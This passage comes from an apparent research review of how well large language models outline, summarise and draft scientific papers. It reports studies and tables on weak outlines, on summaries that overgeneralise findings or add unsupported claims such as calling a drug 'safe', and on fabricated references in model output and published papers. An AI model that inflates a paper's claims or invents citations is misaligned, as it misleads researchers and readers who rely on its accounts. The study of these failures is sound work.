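|---|---|---|---|
| People | 37.23 | 7.21 | 0 |
| Meow | 36.79 | 6.46 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 36.43 | 5.68 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.15 | 5.31 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.88 | 4.17 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 31.72 | 5.66 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.42 | 3.71 | 0.59 |

The best models nearly equal people in total score, but their outlines differ greatly from human ones in structure. The totals are close partly because most models scored higher than people for concise titles. They did much worse at giving important topics more space than minor ones. Ma and colleagues used structural distance as a reward when training Meow, and Meow's score on this criterion was the closest to people's.

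There is other evidence that LLM judges are too generous. *SciSage* (Shi, Kou et al., 2025) describes a system that starts from an outline template, merges drafts from several models and revises the result after automatic criticism. Qwen3-32B, which had also written the text, judged the system's reviews and gave them 100 out of 100 for the flow between sections. Evaluators with master's degrees in computer science then compared ten of the reviews with human ones on the same topics. They preferred the human review on seven topics and the machine's on one, and rated two as equal. (According to the paper's introduction, experts preferred SciSage on seven topics, but the list of verdicts shows the opposite.) The evaluators were comparing whole reviews, but many of their reasons concerned organisation. For example, they called the machine's review of medical LLMs disjointed and its grouping of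 topics in another review incoherent.

Judges may also reward detail for its own sake. Pedinotti and Santus compared two ways of retrieving papers for 33 reviews in natural language processing. The baseline system fetched abstracts similar to each section's topic. Their own system could also extract items such as datasets or methods from the abstracts, sort them into categories and give the result to the planning model. On a scale from 1 to 5, judges rated the structured system's outlines higher for depth (2.81 to 2.67) and logical structure (3.73 to 3.58), although the difference in logic could be chance. The structured outlines were also further from human practice, with an average of 4.40 subsections per section, compared with 4.15 for the baseline and 1.28 for the human reviews. Both systems' prompts asked for three to five subsections per section, which explains some of the uniformity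 in their outlines.

### What a low match means

A machine outline can match a human one poorly because it uses different words or divides the subject in another reasonable way, and neither is a fault. A natural baseline would be how well two experts' outlines match each other, but none of these studies measured that. In the Meow results, the human outline has a distance of 0 only because it is the reference.

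The closest evidence on human agreement concerns taxonomies, in which people sort papers into a tree of topics. *SurveyWeave* (2026) notes that an outline must also put the topics in an order that readers can follow, so people probably disagree about outlines at least as much as about taxonomies. For *TaxoBench* (2026), computer science graduate students sorted the papers behind ten published reviews, and two students covered all ten. Scores for how well their groups matched a single reference taxonomy were unstable between students, but scores that took account of the hierarchy were stable. The students' trees averaged 4.60 and 4.70 levels, against 4.70 for the experts' trees and 3.10 for those of Kimi-K3, a recent Chinese model. People may therefore agree on how finely to divide a field even when they disagree about where a paper belongs.

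They also disagree about quality. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Taxonomy Generation for Scientific Papers via LLM-Guided Multi-Aspect Clustering* (2025) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.31 among experts rating taxonomies and 0.24 between humans and LLMs, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The human outline is not always better. In the SurveyAgent-HKA study, one evaluator preferred the machine's review of methods for speeding up LLMs because the human version was "too flat".

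An F1 of 38 is therefore weak evidence that an outline is bad, since a second expert might not score much higher. But people who compare whole reviews usually prefer the human one, and often mention structure. The machine outlines in these studies were probably worse than the human ones, though by less than the match scores suggest. Most of the models were small or from 2024 and 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 may well do better. However, many of the reviews were published before the models' training ended, so a model may have remembered an outline rather than worked it out.

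### Ordinary research papers

Almost all this evidence concerns review articles. A published review lists the papers it drew on, so researchers can give a model the same material and compare the results. An ordinary research paper draws on its authors' data and notes, which other people seldom have.

Many scientific papers use the same four main sections (introduction, methods, results and discussion), so comparing a model's headings with the paper's would reveal little about the quality of its outline. Even an outline made from the title alone would score well. The important choices are which result comes first, which comparison is the main one and how much room to give findings that don't fit. A model can only help with these choices if it has the author's notes.

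Published advice on using LLMs in research is mostly based on experience. In *Ten simple rules for using large language models in science, version 1.0* (2024), the environmental scientists Smith, Bello and colleagues warn that models may follow a field's existing story closely and neglect gaps in knowledge. They suggest using LLMs only after the creative work and hypothesis testing are done. For outlining, this would mean waiting until the results are in. A model given only the title of the hand-washing study, without the finding that the doctors never changed their behaviour, may plan a paper about how reminders work.

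### What an outline leaves out

The most serious error in an outline may be a missing heading, which an author can overlook when checking line by line. The review outline in the hand-washing example has no heading for the two papers on skin damage, although sore hands might be why some nurses avoid the gel.

Real systems can also leave topics out of an outline. Neither machine outline of the factuality review had a section on multimodal LLMs, which handle images as well as text. Both systems could search the publicly available papers cited in the human-written review. But the model planning the main sections received only the 20 abstracts closest to the topic, which may not have included any from the multimodal papers.

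The SurveyAgent-HKA team examined their system's reviews by hand and counted 13 cases of missing key topics or sections and six in which different sections followed the same pattern. They attribute the missing topics partly to sorting papers into a fixed number of groups, which hides small topics and merges related ones. Sorting by similarity also tends to give the most weight to topics with the most papers, although important problems may have few papers because they are new or neglected. This adds to the narrowing that begins with the choice of ideas.

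A heading does not guarantee that the text covers its topic. The team's sample review of LLMs in information retrieval had a subsection called "Document Matching and Ranking", but an evaluator who compared the system's review of that topic with the human-written one found that the system's review lacked work on ranking.

An author who knows the material is more likely to notice what an outline leaves out. Someone outlining her own study will probably see that a result is missing, but someone planning a review of an unfamiliar field would have to read widely to find the gaps. Before asking for an outline, the author can list the topics and findings the paper must include, then check the outline against that list. SurveyAgent-HKA recommends that people step in at this stage, because errors in an outline are hard to correct once the writing has begun.

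## Summarising papers

To save reading time, many researchers give a chat model a paper, or let it fetch one, and ask for the main points. Researchers also give a model their finished manuscript and ask for an abstract. In both tasks the model works from a specific text, so it rarely invents sources, as it may when drafting a literature review. Models often make claims that go further than the paper, though, and an author is much more likely to catch one in an abstract of her own work than in a summary of someone else's.

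### Other people's papers and one's own

Suppose a model writes that phone reminders improve hand washing among hospital staff, when the study found that only the nurses improved, and not for long. A researcher would see the error at once in a draft abstract of her own study because she remembers the results. In a summary of somebody else's trial, she could discover it only by reading the results, which she used the summary to avoid.

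In *Confidence without consensus?*, Hack, Resnik and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash the main text of 15 urology studies and asked each model to write an abstract for every study. Eight urologists read these 45 abstracts and the 15 published ones without knowing which were written by AI. They recognised the AI abstracts 49.3% of the time and found them as credible as the human ones. The study did not check the abstracts against the papers, so it does not show that they were equally accurate. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Scientific Writing* compared 69 abstracts and found that those by ChatGPT and DeepSeek scored higher than the human ones, especially for clarity and coherence. Because readers respond to qualities like these, the author is best placed to catch errors.

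Authors may also keep a model's bolder wording because they like it. They overstate their findings even without a model. *Less is More* (2026) cites studies that found biomedical abstracts leaving out harms, giving numbers that disagreed with the full text or drawing conclusions stronger than the evidence. *SciZoom* (Jang, Lee and Choi, 2026) compared machine learning papers from before and after ChatGPT's release and found 23% less hedging language in the later ones. The drop is consistent with authors accepting more confident wording from models, though writing habits may also have changed for other reasons.

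### Measuring overgeneralisation

Overgeneralisation means stating a finding more broadly than the study supports. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) is the largest test of it in LLM summaries. The study used 100 abstracts from leading medical journals, 100 from general science journals such as *Nature* and *Science*, and 100 full medical articles. Ten models produced 4,900 summaries, 4,300 from abstracts and 600 from articles.

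Four of the models came from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-4.5), three from Anthropic (Claude 2, 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet), two from Meta (LLaMA 2 70B and LLaMA 3.3 70B) and one from DeepSeek. The newest date from early 2025.

Two coders read the result claims in every source text and every summary. They labelled a text "generalised" if it contained at least one of the following, and "restricted" otherwise:

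- a generic, which is a present-tense claim about a whole category with no quantity attached, such as "parental warmth is protective"
- a result in the present tense, which no longer refers only to the people studied
- a recommendation, such as that doctors should offer a treatment

A third researcher, who did not know where the texts came from, recoded 100 of them and largely agreed with the original coding (kappa between 0.79 and 0.95). A summary counted as overgeneralised if it contained a generalised conclusion and the source text did not.

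Peters and Chin-Yee judged summaries against the wording of the original papers, reasoning that someone who asks only for a summary wants the paper's claim and not a wider one. They did not assess whether the broader claims were true. Science relies on generics, and many of them are well supported.

### One sentence, before and after

One of the abstracts reported a trial of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, in young people with type 2 diabetes. It concluded that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg improved blood sugar control more than placebo through 26 weeks, whether or not participants were also taking metformin or basal insulin, and that the drug had no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3's summary described dulaglutide as "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood sugar control in young people with type 2 diabetes.

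| Abstract's conclusion | Model's summary | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| The drug "was superior" | The drug "is" effective | Past tense became present, so a result became a standing fact |
| The young people in the trial | Young people with type 2 diabetes | A sample became a whole category |
| Better than placebo | Effective | The comparison disappeared |
| 0.75 or 1.5 mg once a week | (nothing) | The dose disappeared |
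| Through 26 weeks | (nothing) | The time limit disappeared |
| No effect on BMI | (nothing) | A null result disappeared |
| (nothing about safety) | Safe | The model added a claim |
| A difference between two groups | A "treatment option" | A finding moved towards advice |

The drug did beat placebo, so a reader who sees only the model's summary has no reason to doubt it. A more careful sentence, eight words longer than the model's, would be "In a 26-week trial, weekly dulaglutide improved blood sugar control more than placebo in young people with type 2 diabetes, but did not change their BMI."

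The coding scheme detects the new tense and the new category, but not the missing dose, time limit or null result. In that respect the counts understate the damage. They also include much milder cases. One abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" premature heartbeats, and in GPT-3.5's version coffee "does not significantly increase" them. Many researchers would let that pass. (A similar slip, certainty distortion, occurs when a model rewords an author's own sentences.)

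### What the test found

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many summaries out of 100 contained one for each of three requests: a plain request for a summary, a request to take a deep breath and work step by step, and a request not to introduce any inaccuracies. Four models received only the plain request.

| Model | Plain request | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
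|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | | |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | | |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | | |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |

Subtracting the original 20 gives the net overgeneralisation. For ChatGPT-4o with the plain request, this is 45 points, because 48 summaries broadened a restricted abstract and three narrowed a generalised one. The often-quoted range of 26% to 73% comes from the same calculation for DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3. Six of the ten models broadened claims to a statistically significant degree, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and the three Claude models did not.

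In Peters and Chin-Yee's tests, the choice of company mattered at least as much as the model's release date. ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 did worse than their predecessors, which fits the paper's conclusion that newer models tended to do worse. But ChatGPT-4.5 did better than GPT-4 Turbo, and DeepSeek had no older version in the test.

Asking models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion across the models that received the request (odds ratio 1.90). DeepSeek's count of such conclusions rose from 46 to 87, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. Peters and Chin-Yee compare the increase to people thinking of a pink elephant when told not to, but they did not test this explanation. Their explanation for why models overgeneralise in the first place is more plausible, namely that raters in preference training may favour confident, widely applicable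 answers over precise and cautious ones. They also tested only one wording of the request, which named what to avoid without describing an accurate summary.

Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words, did help. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7, but ordinary chat windows seldom let users change this setting.

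Peters and Chin-Yee also compared LLM summaries of full articles with human summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which experts summarise new medical studies for other experts. The human summaries were not significantly more general than the articles, and the odds of a generalised conclusion were almost five times as high in the LLM summaries as in the human ones. The comparison covered only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, not the Claude models, which had stayed closest to the abstracts. The human summarisers were also unusually careful, and a university press office might have done no better than the models.

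### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on the models of 2026. The closest follow-up, *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026), tested how people and models respond to generics. It worded 18 research conclusions from psychology and medicine in three ways, as a generic ("statins reduce..."), in the past tense and with a hedge. ChatGPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.1 and 432 people rated how widely each conclusion applied and how credible it was. Laypeople rated the generics as broader and more credible than most scientists did, and the two models rated them higher still.

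The study shows that newer models still associate generic statements with broad, credible claims. It does not show that ChatGPT-5 still overgeneralises, because it did not have any model summarise text. The results also suggest that non-specialists are most at risk of being misled. A specialist probably reads "statins reduce cardiovascular events" with the usual reservations, whereas a researcher from another field may read it more as a layperson would.

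Three other studies from 2026 tested the accuracy of summaries more generally, and their results seem to conflict.

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. The sources included novels, news, EU laws and research papers. Raters preferred the human summary 66% to 90% of the time, depending on the model. They scored human summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for faithfulness and informativeness on a five-point scale, but found those of GPT-5.4 and Claude more coherent.

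In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,800 summaries of 200 clinical trials. One person scored 51 of them on six criteria from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). The summaries scored worst on unsupported claims, averaging 1.55, which means at least 23 of the 51 received a 1. The next lowest average was 2.29, for factual accuracy.

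Jang and colleagues got a much better result. They used an LLM to list the contributions of 29,549 papers that had no usable list. Two raters checked 223 of the LLM's statements against the 50 papers they described. On average, the raters judged 91.7% fully supported, 8.3% partly supported and none unsupported.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Source text | What the model wrote | Who judged | Standard |
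|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and Chin-Yee | Abstracts and medical articles | General summary | Two coders, with a third as a check | Conclusion no broader than the source's |
| Liu and colleagues (science papers) | Whole research papers | Article for the public | Three screened crowd workers per summary | Faithfulness from 1 to 5, alongside a human summary |
| Williams | Seven fields from a trial registry | 150 to 200 words for doctors, patients or payers | One person | No claims beyond the trial data |
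| Jang and colleagues | Abstract and introduction of machine learning papers | List of contributions | Two people from the field | Support in the paper |

The studies' different standards explain much of the difference between their results. If a paper claims that "our method improves translation", a summary that repeats the claim would count as generalised for Peters and Chin-Yee but as fully supported for Jang and colleagues. Williams's criterion is stricter in another way. If a summary for patients correctly explains what a cancer drug normally does, but the explanation is not in the registry record, it presumably counts against the model.

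Liu and colleagues used automatic checkers to break summaries into single claims and look for evidence for each. When only the source paper counted as evidence, the human-written science articles scored 0.689 and the five models scored between 0.724 and 0.752. When the checkers could also search the web, the human score rose above the models' scores, because the human writers had added true background that was not in the paper. Such background helps general readers, but the source-only score, on which the models did better, is more useful to a researcher who wants to know what a particular paper found.

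Results also depend on whether researchers count statements or whole summaries. Jang and colleagues found that 91.7% of statements were fully supported, but only 67% of papers had a list in which every statement was. With about 4.5 statements per paper, this is close to the 68% expected if errors were spread randomly (0.917^4.5 ≈ 0.68). Williams cites a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians found unfaithful content in 1.47% of 12,999 sentences from clinical summaries, and 44% of those errors were major. At that rate, a 20-sentence summary would have about a one in four chance of containing at least one unfaithful sentence.

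The length of the source matters too. Liu and colleagues divided the science papers into three groups by length and had LLM judges score the summaries. Human summaries scored 0.26 points higher on faithfulness for the shortest papers and 0.57 points higher for the longest. Listing a paper's contributions from its abstract and introduction is easier, because the authors have already stated most of the answer in a page or two.

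How much models overgeneralise also depends on the paper's field. Peters and Chin-Yee tested models on 200 abstracts, 100 of them medical and 100 from general science journals. A generalised conclusion already appeared in 88 of the general science abstracts, but in only 20 of the medical ones. The four older models' summaries of the general science abstracts contained between 83 and 91 generalised conclusions, which is hardly any change. The alarming percentages therefore come from medicine, where top journals prefer authors to report results in the past tense, and a model has more caution to remove.

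These figures depend on who did the rating. One of Jang and colleagues' two raters found every statement supported in 58% of the papers, and the other in 76%. Williams relied on one rater, so we can't know how far a second would have agreed. Agreement can be very poor when experts rate overall quality. In *Leveraging prompt-driven generative AI for systematic reviews in digital psychiatry*, experts rated article summaries by GPT-5's Deep Research mode and by people almost identically (8.06 and 7.97), but agreement between the experts was only 0.06 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so we can infer little about accuracy from the similar ratings. *Using Large Language Models to Summarize Evidence in Biomedical Articles* found that models and human annotators made comparable errors, but it was a small exploratory study.

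Prompts affected the results less consistently than Peters and Chin-Yee's backfire might suggest. Williams's prompt forbade outside information, but unsupported claims were still the most serious problem. Liu and colleagues found that more guidance helped a little. When the models were given a one-sentence request, human summaries beat theirs on faithfulness 74% of the time. This fell to 68% with detailed instructions, and to 64% when each model also compared its draft with the source and revised it. These figures come from only 120 source texts, so the differences may be partly chance. Still, telling a model what to check seems more promising than telling it to be accurate.

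Asking a model narrow questions about a paper may be safer than making open requests. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), models answered set questions about papers on microbes and cancer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made no false or distorted statements in 75 answers, though this is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%. The smaller GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash made a few errors, all in answers to questions about methods.

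Summaries of whole papers fared worse. *Sci-Surf* (2026) describes a system that turns papers into blog-style posts. When Gemini worked from the PDF, an LLM judge found an average of 0.43 critical errors and 0.86 minor ones. There were fewer errors when the system supplied the paper as cleanly structured text. The judge's verdicts agreed only moderately with human ones (kappa of 0.45), so the counts are approximate.

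### When the source is at fault

A summary can be faithful to a text that is itself misleading. Many papers are behind paywalls, so a chat model that looks for one may find only the abstract. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) used an OpenAI model to rate how strongly each paper stated its main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. Except in the social sciences and humanities, abstracts generally made stronger claims than discussions, where authors usually put their reservations.

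A model is unlikely to tone down a paper's overstated claims. Lyu and Ke (2025), in *Not too long do read*, asked five openly available models for very short summaries of 35,621 biomedical abstracts and compared them with summaries that researchers had written for annotated bibliographies. About 46% of the words in the researchers' summaries did not appear in the abstract, compared with 33% to 40% for the models. A summary that reuses an abstract's wording will tend to keep its level of certainty. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), the specialists commented that the AI summaries quoted their sources accurately but sometimes repeated incorrect information from weak ones.

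Researchers can avoid part of this problem by giving the model the full paper and asking about the discussion and limitations directly. They can also ask which passage supports each claim and read that passage, which would have exposed most of the changes to the dulaglutide sentence. Checking these passages does not help with material the summary omits. Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, argue that how much an AI summary removes matters less than whether the reader can recover it, and that AI literature tools should report both.

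## Drafting and completing text, including references

A model that drafts text has only what the author has typed to work from, which is often very little, whereas a model that summarises a paper has the paper itself. Suppose the researcher who studies hand washing writes "Phone reminders have improved hand hygiene in several hospitals" and asks a chat model to finish the paragraph with references. Her sentence leaves out which hospitals these were, how large the improvement was, how long it lasted and who reported it, so the model has to supply these details from its parameters, along with references to support them.

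If a researcher pastes in full notes on her study and asks for a methods section, the model mostly supplies the wording, and she can check each sentence against the notes. The risk of error is greatest in introductions and literature reviews, which need many facts about other people's work.

### How a false reference arises

A reference follows a strict pattern of surnames, year, title, journal and page numbers, and the model predicts it like any other text. It usually gets references to famous papers right. For an obscure paper, it can still predict a likely next word at every step, even if the reference never appeared in its training text. For example, it might produce the surname of someone who publishes on hospital infections, a recent year, a title containing "mobile phone reminders" and "hand hygiene", and a journal that publishes such studies. Each part is plausible, but the paper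 may not exist.

The measurements fit this account. Tang, Duan and Cai (2024), in *Large Language Models for Automated Literature Review*, found that the real papers Claude 3.5 Sonnet named averaged 652 to 1,984 citations, depending on the discipline. According to Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Linardon and colleagues found that GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on major depression, but 28% to 29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. In Naser's own test, all ten models fabricated more references when asked for "recent and influential" work than for "seminal and foundational" work. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, mentions a study in which only 0.6% of ChatGPT's references on scientific topics with a broad consensus were false.

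Invented references often contain real parts. An early study that Naser describes found that many false references combined real authors with invented titles. A writer who trusts a reference because it names a leading researcher is therefore relying on the part that the model was most likely to get right.

### Real papers that do not support the sentence

A reference can also lead to a real paper that does not support the claim it is cited for. These two errors need different checks, and some cases fall between them.

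| Error | Hand-washing example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated reference | No such trial exists | Searching for the title |
| Wrong details | The trial exists, but the year and pages belong to another paper | Comparing the reference with the publisher's record |
| Unsupported claim | The trial exists, but it tested posters and not phones | Reading the relevant part of the paper |
| Misattributed quotation | The words are real, but they come from a different paper | Searching the full text of the cited paper |

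The first check takes a minute, but the third may take half an hour. An author who finds that a paper exists may also think the checking is finished. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, considers inaccurate AI citations of real papers the "bigger and more important problem", according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

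*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) reports a misattributed quotation that easy checks would miss. Google's NotebookLM, which answers from documents the user uploads, attributed the quotation to a 2024 article. The article exists and the sentence is real, but a referee wrote it in a comment on the manuscript, and it does not appear in the article.

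### How often models invent references

Tang and colleagues tested five models from 2024 without search tools, using the topics of 1,105 review articles published in 2023. When the models only listed ten references on each topic, 52% of the best model's references matched real works. When they wrote a 1,000-word review with ten references, the best figure rose to 59%. GPT-4o improved the most, from 22% to 51%. Tang and colleagues suggest that the text and its references constrain each other, so that a sentence about a particular finding limits which papers can be cited for it.

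Naser tested more recent models, also without search, and checked 69,557 references against three databases. The share of fabricated references ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5 mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These rates are slightly too high, because a second check of 75 flagged references found that 8 were real. Most of the models were small, cheap versions, and the leading models of late 2026 probably do better. Newer models did not always improve on older ones. GPT-5 mini fabricated a far smaller share than GPT-4o mini (45.3%), but Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated a larger share than Haiku 3.5 (48.8%).

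Naser also found that asking several models, or the same model several times, helps to filter out false references. When at least three models named the same work, it was real 95.6% of the time, and when one model named it at least twice in three attempts, it was real 88.9% of the time. Invented references vary from one attempt to the next, while well-known papers recur, so this filter will tend to discard real but little-known papers, which an author is least likely to find without help.

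Even a low error rate matters in a long reference list. If each reference has a chance r of being false, its chance of being sound is 1 − r, and the chance that all n references in a list are sound is (1 − r)^n. The chance that at least one is false is therefore

1 − (1 − r)^n

| Chance that a reference is false | At least one in a list of 10 | At least one in a list of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% |
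| 2% | 18% | 64% |
| 11.4% | 70% | 99.8% |

The formula also shows why an author has to check every reference. Suppose 11.4% of a model's references are false and the author catches 95% of the false ones. About 0.57% of the references are then still false, and a paper with 50 references has a one in four chance of containing at least one.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, which is not quite true. An author who accepts one reference without looking it up has probably accepted others, so false references cluster. Fewer papers contain a false reference than the formula predicts, but the affected papers contain more of them.

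### Drafting from supplied papers

Giving the model the papers it may cite removes most fabrication. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) reports tests in which 11 models each chose about ten references from papers they were shown. GPT-4.1 mini did worst, with 1.1% of its citations matching none of the papers, while five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had no such citations. At GPT-4.1 mini's rate, about one in ten lists of ten references would still contain a false one.

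In *Towards AI-Assisted Research Writing*, Garg, Shaik and colleagues (2025) had five models write introductions for 3,900 machine learning papers from two 2025 conferences. They compared the models' citations with those in the published papers, and varied the input to one model, Llama 4 Maverick.

| What the model received | Its citations that were on the paper's own list | Share of that list it cited |
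|---|---|---|
| Title | 24% | 9% |
| Title and abstract | 36% | 12% |
| Title, abstract and details of related papers | 94% | 56% |

A citation missing from the paper's reference list may still be a real and suitable work, so the first two rows do not show that the model invented 76% and 64% of its references. Part of the increase in the last row is automatic, because the model was given that list to choose from.

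Garg and colleagues also rated 80 of the introductions themselves, out of 5. Without any examples, Llama 4 Maverick scored 4.60 for avoiding invented content and 4.30 for the flow of ideas, but only 3.40 for how well its citations fitted their context and 3.30 for how well it summarised the paper's contributions. Giving it three sample introductions raised both lower scores to 4.20. The ratings are rough, since only one person scored each introduction, but the weak points make sense. A title and abstract leave out details of the study, and the drafts tended to omit research questions and lists of contributions that were not in the input, which an author can supply directly.

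Literature reviews are harder because the model has to relate many papers to one another. Al Kalbani and colleagues started from a human-written review of 102 articles on the Spanish plume, a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. They gave the same articles to NotebookLM, OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.6 Sol) and Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Opus 5), and asked each to write a critical synthesis on ten themes. Two experts, one of them the lead author of the human review, scored the results from 1 to 5 without knowing which tool had written which.

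None of the three tools invented a reference. Both experts gave every synthesis a higher average for accuracy (3.6 to 4.3) than for insight (2.3 to 4.2). The second expert called the texts "fine, but quite uninsightful". The experts disagreed about which synthesis was best. The human review's lead author gave Claude's an overall average of 4.32, while the other expert gave it 2.82 and slightly preferred Codex's.

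The prompt probably explains some of the lack of insight. Its rules discouraged unsupported statements and did nothing to encourage interpretation, so it was safest for the tools to report the articles' contents. The rules also forbade calling anything a consensus unless the articles demonstrated it. NotebookLM still wrote of "absolute consensus", and all three tools described agreement in the literature too confidently. Models similarly overgeneralise the findings of single papers, but checking a claim about 102 papers takes far longer.

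Checking the references would not have caught some of the errors. In one synthesis, a warm air current brought cooler air. Another described the plume as warm and moist, as several of the articles do, although the original definition is warm, dry air above a moist layer. The tools also had trouble classifying the articles. All three identified the 18 that discuss the plume in depth, but they also classified 40% to 79% of the 84 passing mentions as in-depth. A draft review based on these classifications would make the evidence seem much more extensive than it is.

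A structured output is easier to check than prose. Al Kalbani and colleagues also asked each tool for a table with one row per article, including a supporting quotation and its page number, and used a script to search the articles for the quotations. Every quotation from Codex and Claude was accurate, whereas NotebookLM altered the wording of 7 of its 101 quotations and gave the wrong page for more than half of the rest. Al Kalbani and colleagues advise authors not to use such a synthesis as draft text, but to check each of its claims.

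### What search changes

Retrieval systems can supply papers to a language model automatically. OpenScholar (Asai et al., *Nature*, 2026) answers questions about scientific literature. It searches a large collection of open-access papers for relevant passages, ranks them, and gives the best ones to a language model, which writes an answer that cites them. The model then generates feedback on its answer, and the system can search again to fill gaps. Finally, the system checks whether the cited passages support the statements. Because the references come from a database of real papers, the model no longer has to generate them from its parameters.

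Even with search, a model can only cite what it finds. Al Kalbani and colleagues asked five AI tools to find every article that mentions the Spanish plume. The best tool found 42 of the 102 articles, and all five together found 57. Together they found 78% of the articles published since 2020 but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019. Many of the missing articles were missed because the tools lacked access. After the researchers logged in through a university library, Codex's total rose from 42 to 82 and Claude Code's from 15 to 79. A chat model without such access may therefore draft a literature review that leans towards recent and freely available work, and the author won't be able to tell this from the text.

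General chat products with search also have looser controls on where their references come from than a purpose-built system does. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the web addresses that ten models with search gave as sources. Between 5% and 18% did not work. Between 3% and 13% also had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, and had probably never existed, although the archive is incomplete and some may have been real pages. The highest rate, 13.3%, was for the deep research mode of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which runs many searches and writes a long report. OpenAI's equivalent had a rate of 3.5%, so a long report does not necessarily contain more invented addresses.

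This problem has a simple remedy. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that tests whether a web address works, and let them correct their answers. The share of broken addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The much smaller GPT-5 nano also used the program, but often still proposed addresses that it had flagged as broken.

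Unsupported claims are far more common than broken links. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) tested 14 models with search on 130 research questions, using an LLM judge to compare each claim with the page cited for it. For each of the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on the right topic. But the share of claims supported by the cited page ranged from only 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

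These figures probably exaggerate the problem for a careful author. When uncertain, the judge counted a claim as unsupported, and a citation at the end of a passage counted for every uncited sentence before it, including any it was not meant to support. The questions were also general, not requests for a literature review. However, Al Kalbani and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues in which about 30% of the statements GPT-4o made with web search were not supported by their sources. Even the more favourable figures are far worse than the rates for broken links.

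When Onweller and colleagues let models search more by raising the limit on tool uses from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links stayed as reliable and relevant as before. The researchers suspect that models confuse facts from different sources when combining many pages. An author may therefore do better with several narrow questions than with one long report.

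Search therefore mostly removes errors that an author could have found by looking up a title, and leaves those that can only be found by reading the source. In the risk formula, the chance of an error falls, but the chance of missing a remaining error rises.

### False references in published papers

Tests of models show what the models give authors, but not what authors then publish. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of published references, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central. The first three hold preprints, and PubMed Central holds mostly biomedical journal articles.

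The researchers searched two large databases for each title and found 95.1% of them. An LLM then removed items that were not academic works, such as web pages, and a program extracted the remaining titles again, which left 1.54% without a match. A final search in Google Scholar found some of these.

Many unmatched references are real, because databases miss some works and software misreads some titles. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured how far the unmatched share had risen above its level before ChatGPT, rather than judging individual references. In a hypothetical example, if 1.0% of references had no match before 2023 and 1.3% have none now, the estimated rate of fabricated references is 0.3%. The actual unmatched share was stable until late 2022 and rose most steeply from the middle of 2024.

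| Collection | Estimated fabricated share, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

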